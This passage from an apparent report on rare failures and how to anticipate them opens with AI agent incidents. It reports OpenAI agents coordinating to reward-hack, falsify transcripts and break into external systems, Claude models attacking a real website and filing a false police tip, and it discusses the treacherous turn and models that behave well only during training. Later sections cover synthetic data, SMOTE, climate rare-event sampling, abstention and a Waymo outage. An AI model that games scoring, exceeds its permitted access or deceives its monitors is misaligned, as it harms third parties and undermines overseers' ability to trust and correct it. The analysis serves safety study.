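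*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and some ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the group.

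Many of these agents had an impossible exercise. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden code without solving the exercise, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the code. They therefore spent most of their effort finding out how the scoring worked and how to fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scoring program made no such check, so this effort did not improve their scores.

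Unlike a one-in-ten-million answer, this failure was common once the conditions were right, but earlier tests had lacked those conditions. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, more than one in 100 joined the message board. Of the 533 agents active there as the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly joined in. One agent's discovery also raised the chance that hundreds of others would do the same, so forecasts that multiply the probabilities of separate failures would be as misleading here as they were for mortgage defaults.

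People had already described most parts of the attack. Cheating on a test's scoring is known as reward hacking, and OpenAI recalls an example from about ten years earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game collected the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Jones and colleagues had tested models in 2025 for power-seeking and for copying data out of a system. But they questioned one model at a time, so they could not have found out what a thousand agents might do together. The attack was a new combination of familiar parts, like the trailer carrying traffic lights, so by the definitions used here it was a gray swan and not a novel event.

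OpenAI also had direct warnings. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, during training, and another reached the internet on May 26. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed both kinds of behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand how significant this behavior was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found that unauthorized communication and complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It could measure this trend well partly because the investigation had shown what to look for.

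### Claude on real websites

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found four incidents involving its own models, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

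Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, which is nearly meaningless as a probability because most of the transcripts presumably came from settings in which nothing comparable could have happened. The relevant rate is how often Claude attacks a real system when it has the means and the instructions to attack something, and that must be far higher.

The false description of the setting explains part of the behavior, though probably not all of it. In a September assessment, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked after the company edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Anthropic also says that the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never coordinated with other agents or hid what they had done. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

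On October 9, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model reached a page about an unsolved killing and used the police department's form to say it had seen someone matching the suspect's description, although the page contained no such description. The message went to spam and never reached investigators, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

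The instructions had forbidden Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but not to fill in forms. Whoever wrote them had evidently thought about several kinds of harm, but not a false statement to the police. Other cases in the same disclosure involved known kinds of misconduct, such as exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

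### Whether small failures come first

If serious AI failures usually follow smaller ones of the same kind, developers can learn from the small ones. OpenAI comes close to this view in calling the break-in a "warning shot", and has used it to tighten its isolation and monitoring of agents. Similarly, a series of case studies by Anthropic's alignment researchers describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and coaching a human, so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. There is some evidence that this works. In earlier tests, models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests.

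The opposing view is that some failures will first appear when a more capable system gets the chance to act. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version, the "treacherous turn", in which a system with harmful aims would have reason to cooperate until people could no longer correct it, and only then act on those aims. Wu and Hilton discuss a related possibility, that a model might look for signs that it is in training and behave well only there. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in use. Both ideas rest mainly on reasoning about what a capable system would do.

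A failure can also occur without warning when there is no deception. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment in 10% of the cases where it finds a way out, and developers run each new model 10 million times.

| Model | Chance per run of finding a way out | Expected escapes in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |
| Second | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| Third | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

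All three models have the same tendency to try to escape and differ only in their ability to do it. Developers who release the second model have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one escape before they build the third. Developers who go straight from the first to the third will probably see no escapes from the first and about a thousand from the third. Whether small failures come before large ones therefore depends partly on how much more capable each new model is than the last.

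The break-in gives some support to both views. Smaller incidents occurred two months earlier, as the first view predicts. But Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible were using an extremely large amount of reasoning. Tests of single agents, or of agents allowed less reasoning, would have suggested a much milder problem.

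These incidents show little sign of agents biding their time. The agents at OpenAI discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, when agents considered falsifying their transcripts, it was to fool the scoring program, not people. But about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, which a human reader would also see. Investigators can study only the incidents that somebody detected, so these are weak evidence about agents that hide successfully.

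Wu and Hilton suggest one way to look for a system's failures before they happen. A tester would construct a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the system might meet in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action across that range. The tester would also have to define catastrophe strictly enough that the system could not meet the definition by accident. No current method comes close to this. Their own tests covered one token at a time, in models with at most four layers.

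On present evidence, the first view is the better guide to systems that grow more capable in small steps and do not hide what they do, but it gives little reason for confidence about a system that makes a large jump in capability or has learned to deceive its monitors. An early failure also helps only if people understand it. After the July 5 security incident, OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service that the agents had been using, which also erased their messages. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 8, and by that evening the agents had set up a new message board.

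## Making data for events that have not happened

Waiting for failures means accepting the damage they do, so many researchers use synthetic data, which a simulator or a generative model produces. Gu and colleagues write that this approach "transforms data-scarce modeling challenges into data-sufficient opportunities". A computer can produce a million simulated floods overnight, but it needs information about how high floods rise and how often they occur, and the value of the data depends on where that information comes from.

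### Why processing records adds no information

Suppose a program generates new records from a set of old ones, using nothing else except random numbers. Let W stand for the unknown facts about the world, D for the old records and S for the synthetic ones. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the old records could run the program at home, so its output can't be evidence of anything beyond them.

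Forgetting this leads to false confidence. The analyst who estimated a tail's shape from 40 excesses had a standard error of 0.17. If they generated a million values from the fitted distribution and repeated the estimate, the standard error would appear to be 0.001. But the new estimate would be close to the first whether or not the first was right, and the true standard error would still be 0.17.

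Generated data contains new information only if the generator uses something besides the records. It may use data from other places, a physical law, which rests on many earlier observations, or an assumption. For example, a developer who adds mirror images of photographs to a training set assumes that a cat facing left is still a cat when it faces right. That assumption is correct, and it helps a program learn more from the same photographs. Assumptions about disasters can help in the same way, but generating data from an assumption doesn't test it.

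### Interpolating between rare cases

The best-known method for making rare examples is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which dates from 2002. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite it. SMOTE takes a rare example, x₁, and finds its five nearest neighbors among the other rare examples. It picks one of them, x₂, at random and places a new example somewhere on the line between the two:

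new example = x₁ + λ(x₂ − x₁)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one patient with a rare disease is 40 years old with a temperature of 38 °C, and another is 60 with 39 °C, a λ of 0.5 produces a patient of 50 with 38.5 °C.

The information SMOTE adds is the assumption that anyone whose measurements fall between those of two sick patients would also be sick. That is often reasonable, though a midpoint can have a combination of laboratory values that no real patient could have. SMOTE can't make an event more extreme than the worst one on record, because every new value lies between two old ones. It also tends to make extreme values rarer. If it paired examples at random, the variance of the new values would be two-thirds that of the old ones, since the average of (1 − λ)² + λ² is 2/3 when λ, the new point's position between the pair, is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Choosing near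 neighbors limits the shrinkage but doesn't prevent it.

How much SMOTE appears to improve predictions depends on who tested it and what they compared it with. In papers that proposed a new variant of SMOTE, the variant beat the original in 79% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and in 68 of 69 papers that proposed a method for imbalanced data, the proposed method ranked best. A large independent benchmark from 2019 found that SMOTE helped four fairly simple kinds of model. With decision trees, for example, the chance of ranking a random rare case above a random common one rose from 0.812 to 0.881. But the benchmark didn't test stronger models or the simpler remedy of lowering the threshold for raising an alarm. When Intharah and colleagues tested two stronger methods, random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE made no significant difference to how well they ranked cases. Adjusting the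 threshold gave a better balance between false alarms and missed cases.

SMOTE can also damage calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, using SMOTE and two simpler methods to make the classes equal in size. The table shows their results for one model, which predicts undiagnosed diabetes in a group where 4% of people have it. The last row is a calculation added for comparison.

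| Training data | Chance of ranking a sick person above a healthy one | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 |
| Sick people repeated | 0.83 | 0.162 |
| Healthy people discarded | 0.83 | 0.184 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 |
| No model, a 4% risk for everyone | 0.50 | 0.038 |

By the Brier score, the models trained on the three altered data sets all did worse than telling everyone that their risk is 4%. Across all the data sets, models trained on altered data ranked patients no better overall and had worse Brier scores. But Andersen and colleagues tried only making the classes equal in size, and a milder correction might do less damage. Their rarest outcome made up nearly 2% of cases, so these results concern uncommon events, not unprecedented ones.

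Dividing the predicted odds by the weight corrects a model trained on reweighted cases, but not one trained with SMOTE. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), the correction barely changed the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which went from 0.090 to 0.096. The formula assumes that only the share of rare cases has changed, but SMOTE also changes what those cases look like. Adjusting the probabilities to fit real cases did correct them, but that requires setting aside some real rare cases.

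Synthetic examples can also make test results misleading. If a researcher applies SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets, some training examples will be blends of test examples. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications make this mistake. They cite a review that found more than 20 studies reporting almost perfect predictions of premature birth. The scores collapsed when the reviewers split the data first.

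### Generative models and heavy tails

A generative model makes its examples from random noise. Unlike SMOTE, it can produce values beyond the largest on record. But the noise usually follows a normal distribution, whose very thin tail limits how heavy the output's tail can be.

Most neural networks have a bounded slope, meaning that moving the input z by one unit moves the output T(z) by at most some fixed amount L. The output therefore obeys

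|T(z)| ≤ |T(0)| + L × |z|

The network can produce an enormous output only from an enormous input, and normally distributed noise is almost never that large. Jaini and others proved in 2020 that a function with bounded slope always turns light-tailed noise into light-tailed output, a general theorem that *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) restates. A tail is heavy here if it thins more slowly than any exponential curve, as a power law does.

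The table shows the size of the effect for a slope of at most 10 and an output of 0 when the noise is 0. The last column gives a power law with an exponent of 3, set to match the network at 30.

| Size of output | Network exceeds it at most once in | Power law exceeds it once in |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 370 | 370 |
| 50 | 1.7 million | 1,700 |
| 100 | 7 × 10^22 | 14,000 |

If a generator's input noise has a fixed range, so does its output. *Pareto GAN* (2021) describes a network trained on heavy-tailed data with this kind of noise as input. Every value it generated was between −15 and 15.

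The theorem concerns the far tail. A network with a steep enough slope can match any finite set of records, so a good fit to the data doesn't show that the limit no longer applies. Developers can remove the limit by supplying heavier-tailed noise or by using functions whose slope keeps growing. They must then decide how heavy the tail should be, usually by estimating it from the same few extreme records, and that estimate is as uncertain as any other based on them, so the model may still produce the wrong tail.

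Training on generated data can also make rare events disappear from the data. Suppose one record in 1,000 describes a rare event, and a model that has learned this rate exactly generates 1,000 new records. There is a 37% chance that none of them describes the event. If none does, the next model, trained only on these records, cannot bring the event back. After ten rounds of generating records and training on them, the chance that the event has vanished is about 84%.

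Real models can lose rare cases faster than this, because developers often choose settings that favor likely outputs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that such settings remove rare options from generated text. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that the variety of the data must eventually collapse if synthetic data entirely replace real data in every round. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies showing that keeping the real data alongside the synthetic data prevents complete collapse. This preserves the rare cases already recorded but does not extend the data beyond them.

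### Searching a physical model for extremes

Simulators built on physical laws are more likely to contain information about events that nobody has seen. Their main difficulty is the computing time they need. A climate model has to simulate thousands of years to produce a few heat waves of the kind expected once in a thousand years, and it spends almost all of that time on ordinary weather. Rare-event sampling concentrates computing time on the runs most likely to become extreme and keeps track of each run's probability.

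Finkel and O'Gorman (2025), in *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, generated examples of extreme rain and heat on a simplified planet covered by ocean. They used a form of multilevel splitting, the method that Parulekar and Liu applied to language models. Each round discards the milder half of a set of 60-day simulations and replaces it with slightly altered copies of the rest. The changes have to begin some days before a rainstorm, because otherwise the storm can pass before two nearly identical runs diverge. With 20 simulated years, they estimated extremes that occur once in 100 to 150 years, five to ten times faster than by ordinary simulation.

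In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025), Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues used an AI model to choose which simulation runs to copy. They studied week-long August heat waves over France and the American Midwest in PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model. They trained the AI model on 100 years of PlaSim's weather, then ran 400 simulations, pausing them at intervals so the AI model could forecast how hot each would become. They copied the runs with the hottest forecasts and ended many of the others. If a run becomes four copies, each counts for a quarter as much, so poor forecasts make the final estimate noisier but do not bias it.

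PlaSim is cheap enough that they could also run 50,000 ordinary simulations for comparison.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary simulations | Accurate up to heat waves that occur about once in 50 years |
| Rare-event sampling guided by current temperature | Wrongly suggests a limit on heat beyond about once in 100 years |
| Extreme value theory, from 400 simulations | Range includes the right answer but is up to four times as wide as with AI guidance |
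| AI model alone, 50,000 runs | Wrong even for events that occur about once in ten years |
| 400 simulations guided by the AI model | Accurate up to about once in 50,000 years |

For 10,000-year heat waves, AI guidance produced examples more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. Over France, the gain in precision of the estimated probability was smaller, peaking at a factor of 25 and falling to 10 for the rarest events. The physical model simulated the heat waves, and the AI model helped find them sooner by predicting which runs were heading toward extreme heat. On its own, the AI model couldn't produce extreme heat with the right frequency.

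The comparison shows that the method recovers PlaSim's own tail, but Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely that tail matches the real one. They also held the climate constant. A more detailed model would probably be more realistic, but running it 50,000 times as a check would take too much computing. Lancelin told Physics World that without such a comparison there is "no way to know whether we have made a garbage prediction". Anyone relying on a detailed model's tail would therefore have to judge it by the model's physics, its record in milder weather and the method's success in PlaSim.

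Hakim and Agrawal searched for a single extreme storm without trying to estimate its probability. They began with the weather of September 22, 2022, when Hurricane Fiona was moving north over the Atlantic. They used gradient descent to adjust this starting weather, rather than a network's parameters, with a penalty that kept the changes small. After 1,000 steps, a model that combines physical equations with learned corrections predicted an intense storm off the mid-Atlantic coast two days after the starting date. The altered Fiona turned west, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 for Sandy. Without the changes, the model put the storm near Nova Scotia at 976 hPa.

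The result depends on how much change the penalty allows. With a penalty five times as strong, the pressure fell only to about 940 hPa, and with no penalty it fell to 896. Hakim and Agrawal call their choice arbitrary. As a check, they compared the trough of cold air that merged with the storm against balloon measurements since the early 1960s. At −22 °C, it was about as cold as the record for that time of year in Virginia, so the scenario is near the edge of past observations. They also made 1,000 random changes of similar size, and none produced anything close to the altered storm. Such a storm is therefore probably very unlikely, but random trials can't show how unlikely. The model's grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, so the storm's strength is uncertain. A version with a finer grid gave 929 hPa.

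### Simulated roads

The most influential method of this kind for driving is dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues published in 2023. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data so that simulated cars could learn when a dangerous maneuver would best test an automated vehicle. They reweighted the results by how often human drivers make such maneuvers. In trials that combined a real car on a test track with simulated traffic, the method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

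The information in simulated crashes comes from the laws of motion, which are reliable, and from a less reliable model of how people drive. If the model has drivers run red lights a tenth as often as real drivers do, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be about ten times too low, and faster sampling won't correct it.

Newer simulators also generate what a car's sensors would detect. Nvidia released its Cosmos models for this purpose in 2025. In 2026 Waymo described a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that can simulate a tornado or an elephant in the road. The new information in these simulations comes from the enormous and varied video used to train the models, which makes them a promising source of unusual combinations. But a simulated elephant can look convincing without moving like a real one, and the simulation doesn't provide an estimate of how often a car will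 meet one.

### Supplying the tail in advance

Sometimes researchers know roughly how often an extreme value occurs but have no detailed examples of it. Chang and Sapsis (2025) designed a method for this case in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. Their main task was to turn coarse rainfall maps of the United States into detailed ones. They had 25 years of coarse maps but used the matching detailed maps for only the first six months, which included none of the most extreme rain.

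An ordinary network trained on those six months missed the tail completely. Chang and Sapsis added a second term to the quantity that training minimizes:

average error on the six months + λ × distance between two distributions

Here λ sets the weight of the second term. The two distributions are the highest rainfall on each generated map and a reference distribution that the researchers supply. One way to measure the distance between them is to sort equal numbers of values from each and average the gaps between values of the same rank. If the generated maxima are 10, 20 and 30 mm and the reference values are 10, 20 and 90 mm, the distance is 20 mm. Training then pushes the network to produce some much wetter maps.

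With this term, the generated maxima closely matched the true tail, but the typical error across the maps was 8% larger. In *Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data*, an MIT article, Chu (2026) writes that the key is that the method needs no knowledge of past extreme events. That is true of the detailed maps but not of the whole experiment, because Chang and Sapsis took the reference distribution from the full 25 years. They gave the network the heaviness of the tail, and it learned to draw maps consistent with it.

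Many different maps can have the same maximum, so the method doesn't determine where the rain falls. In one case it produced an extreme storm on a day without one. In a simpler test with a single hidden peak, Chang and Sapsis trained 20 networks from different starting points, and the networks put the peak in widely different places. Chang and Sapsis present the outputs as candidates for further study, not as predictions of where an extreme will occur.

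They also tried a reference tail that was deliberately too heavy, and the generated rainfall became heavier to match. A planner could use this to see what a storm might look like if the tail were worse than the records suggest. But a wrong tail produces equally detailed maps, and the planner could not detect the mistake from the maps alone.

### Hiding storms that did happen

The most direct way to test a generator of extreme events is to leave some real extremes out of its training data and check whether it generates similar ones. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* with StormGen, a generative model trained on ten years of hourly rainfall in southeast Texas. Given the first hours of a storm, StormGen generates many versions of how the rest might go. The researchers set a boundary based on combinations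 of duration and peak intensity, and removed all 96 storm windows beyond it from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017.

StormGen then generated 32 versions of each hidden storm from its opening rainfall. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak, and the match did not steadily worsen for more severe storms. For Harvey, StormGen started from one hour of rain. Its median forecast for the next 24 hours over two watersheds north of downtown Houston was 268 mm, compared with a reference figure of 168 mm, and the forecast included a one-in-ten chance of more than about 460 mm.

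This result is much better than that of the AI weather model Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones, which could not produce strong ones. But Tsao and colleagues had instructed StormGen to produce an extreme storm, which may explain some of its success. Suppose a program chose durations and peaks at random, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If each could vary tenfold, about 4% of its storms would match a given target in the middle of the range. If each could vary only 2.5-fold, about 24% would match. How impressive StormGen's 34.4% is therefore depends on how much the instruction narrowed the range.

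The hidden storms may also have differed less from the training data than it seems. The boundary excluded extreme combinations of duration and intensity, so the training data could still have included storms that were very long or very intense but not both. The 96 windows may come from fewer than 96 independent storms, since a long storm can fill several windows.

Even a perfect score would not show how often such storms occur, because a generator that produced a Harvey every ten years could match the hidden storm as well as one that produced a Harvey every thousand years. StormGen tends to generate storms that are too long and too wet, as the Harvey forecast shows, and Tsao and colleagues say that its frequencies need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities. They recommend treating the generated storms as scenarios, not as extra years of record.

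They also examined whether extra scenarios would reveal floods that a short record misses. In one passage of the paper, adding storms to a catalog of 12 historical ones raised the share of later flood patterns with a close match from 60% to 76%. In another, the figures are 72.4% and 96.6%, and the added storms are described as altered historical storms used in place of StormGen's. Neither pair of figures is good evidence about StormGen itself.

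In every test of this kind, researchers can hide only events that have already happened. If a generator succeeds, that is evidence that it can extrapolate from milder events to the worst on record. It is weaker evidence that the generator can extrapolate to something worse still, especially if a new mechanism drives those events. A fair test must also penalize false extremes, because otherwise a generator could pass by producing storms of every conceivable size.

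### Invented crashes

Chang told Chu that the method could be used to explore which interactions lead to a market crash. But none of the five experiments he and Sapsis report involves a market. The missing ingredient would be harder to find there, because a financial system changes after each crisis, while the physical causes of rainfall persist from one decade to the next.

Cont, Cucuringu and colleagues introduced Tail-GAN in 2022, a generator trained to reproduce the value at risk and expected shortfall of a chosen set of trading strategies. In their tests on artificial and real price data, it captured these measures better than other generators did. But the targets came from recorded prices, so the tests support using it to reproduce the kinds of bad days markets have already had. They provide little evidence that it can simulate a crash with a new cause.

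The records are also consistent with very different tails. Suppose one-day falls of at least 5% happen once a year on average, and larger falls follow a power law. Falls of at least 20% would then happen on average once in 64 years if the exponent is 3, and once in 256 years if it is 4. Synthetic prices generated from the first tail would contain four times as many such falls as prices generated from the second. Forty years of real prices containing exactly one such fall would favor the first tail by only 2.5 to 1. Withholding October 1987 from the data and checking whether each generator could produce a similar day would not show which tail is right, because both could.

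## Abstention: declining to answer and handing over

Neither recorded nor synthetic data can prepare a system for every case, so developers often let it abstain on some. When it abstains, the system hands the case to a person or falls back on a safe default, such as stopping. This helps only if the system can tell which cases to abstain on and the person or default handles them better than the system would have.

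### Chow's rule

In papers published in 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to answer. The first paper was about machines that read printed characters. Chow's rule is to abstain when the expected loss from the best available decision is greater than the expected loss from abstaining.

Suppose we assign a loss of 1,000 to a missed disaster, 1 to a false alarm, 0.2 to abstaining and 0 to a correct decision. Let p be the probability of a disaster.

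| Decision | Expected cost | Cheaper than abstaining if |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1,000 × p | p is below 0.0002 |
| Raise the alarm | 1 − p | p is above 0.8 |
| Abstain | 0.2 | |

The system should therefore abstain whenever p lies between 0.0002 and 0.8. If it can't abstain, it should raise the alarm whenever p exceeds 1 in 1,001. At that threshold, either decision has an expected loss of almost 1, so abstaining reduces that loss by about 0.8.

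The rule only requires the system to determine which side of a limit the probability is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If the limit is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the requirement when it objects that the rule is optimal only if the system has the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice.

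However, it is hard to know whether p is really below the lower limit. A hundred past alarms would show, to within about eight percentage points, whether 80% of them were right. By the rule of three, showing that p is below 0.0002 takes 15,000 comparable cases without a disaster. Mistakes at the lower limit can also lead to larger losses. If the system estimates p at 0.0001 when it is really 0.001, it stays silent at an expected loss of 1, five times the loss from abstaining. If it estimates p at 0.85 when it is really 0.75, it raises an alarm at an expected loss of 0.25, only slightly worse than abstaining. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others showing that Chow's rule does poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

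### Answering only the confident cases

Selective prediction is the usual way to implement abstention. The system answers only the cases where its confidence is above a threshold. Developers then compare the error rate among those answers with the coverage, the share of all cases answered. The table gives an invented example with 10,000 cases, ten of them disasters.

| Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate | Disasters missed |
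|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 5% | 10 |
| 90% | 100 | 1.1% | 10 |
| 80% | 40 | 0.5% | 10 |

Abstaining on a fifth of the cases cuts the error rate by nine-tenths but catches none of the ten disasters, because the system gives a high-confidence answer on each. This can happen whenever the system can't distinguish a disaster from an ordinary case. For example, the weather models that Sun and colleagues trained without strong storms gave no sign that their mild forecasts for Hurricane Lee were wrong.

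Language models differ greatly in how readily they abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it fails to answer correctly. In autumn 2026, two Google models had the lowest rate, 4%: Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest share of correct answers, 79%, and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. This implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it did not get right.

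A model that knows a great deal can thus be poor at recognizing what it doesn't know. But a low rate of guessing is not enough either, since a model that declined every question would never guess.

How a test scores wrong answers also affects what developers train for. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests with no penalty for errors encourage models to attempt every question. Its own net score adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score if the model is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, the model should answer only when it was more than 90% sure. A good score on this test therefore doesn't show that a model abstains often enough for use in a hospital.

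### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the model's own confidence with a guarantee. The developer sets aside n cases with known answers that the model did not train on. Each gets a score for how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. To include the true answer at least 90% of the time, the developer finds the score in position

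k = 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up

counting from the lowest. For a new case, the system keeps every possible answer whose score is no higher than that one. If one answer remains, the system gives it. Otherwise it can hand the case to a person.

With 999 cases, k is 900. If the new case comes from the same process as the others, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds however poor the model is, though a poor model will keep many possible answers and hand over many cases.

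The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even if 1% of cases are disasters and the system rules out the true answer in every one of them.

| Kind of case | Share of cases | True answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 91% |
| Disaster | 1% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 90.1% |

The system meets its 90% target even though it fails in every disaster. It also loses the guarantee if conditions change, because new cases no longer come from the same process as the earlier ones. If disasters became ten times as common and nothing else changed, the system would keep the true answer in only 82% of cases.

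Developers can calculate a separate threshold from disasters alone. But k cannot exceed n, so a 90% guarantee for disasters needs at least nine recorded disasters, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. With fewer, the method can never rule out a disaster, so the system can never stay silent.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A system might instead abstain whenever an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike its training data. Such inputs are hard to detect because the developer has plenty of familiar inputs to learn from but few or no unfamiliar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves that in some settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably.

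Detection has limits because any useful detector accepts a wide range of inputs as familiar. If a new kind of input always falls within that range, the detector will miss it, and nothing in the training data rules this out. Guaranteeing detection therefore requires an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. Fang and Li also identify conditions under which detection can be learned, and note that the conditions behind their negative results may not hold in practice.

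Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard, which roughly lets the number of examples needed vary between problems. But a developer who meets this standard may still not know whether they have enough examples.

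Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Among a million inputs, it will catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and flag about 50,000 familiar ones. Someone has to look through more than 500 flagged inputs, on average, to find one that is unfamiliar.

An emergency can also consist entirely of familiar inputs. A self-driving car may be able to handle a dark traffic light but unable to detect that the lights are out across a third of the city.

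### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog. Some cars stood still in traffic while they waited for an answer.

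Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator in a filing that some lights were out by noon, with no notable problems for the first few hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops, not cars. Congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have crossed more than three-quarters of the signals without a long wait. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars.

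The stops still did harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The city acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the cars' effects from the outage's in its records, and it believes that many incidents went unreported because its staff were too busy.

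The second line of help was overloaded too. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers had to move, while the city documented at least four.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and he thought the company should have suspended service earlier.

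Under Chow's rule, the cost of abstaining had changed. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost that can vary from one input to another. In San Francisco, the cost for one car also depended on how many other cars were asking for help. A pause of a few seconds at a dark signal does little harm, but one of many minutes can block an ambulance. A car that sees only its own intersection cannot account for how many others are asking.

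### How requests pile up

In March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, according to KQED. Suppose all 70 are on duty, each request takes one minute, and each car asks for help once an hour, at a random time independent of the other cars. The fleet would send an average of 50 requests a minute, and the operators could handle 70. More than 70 would arrive in only about one minute out of 300, so the staffing looks generous.

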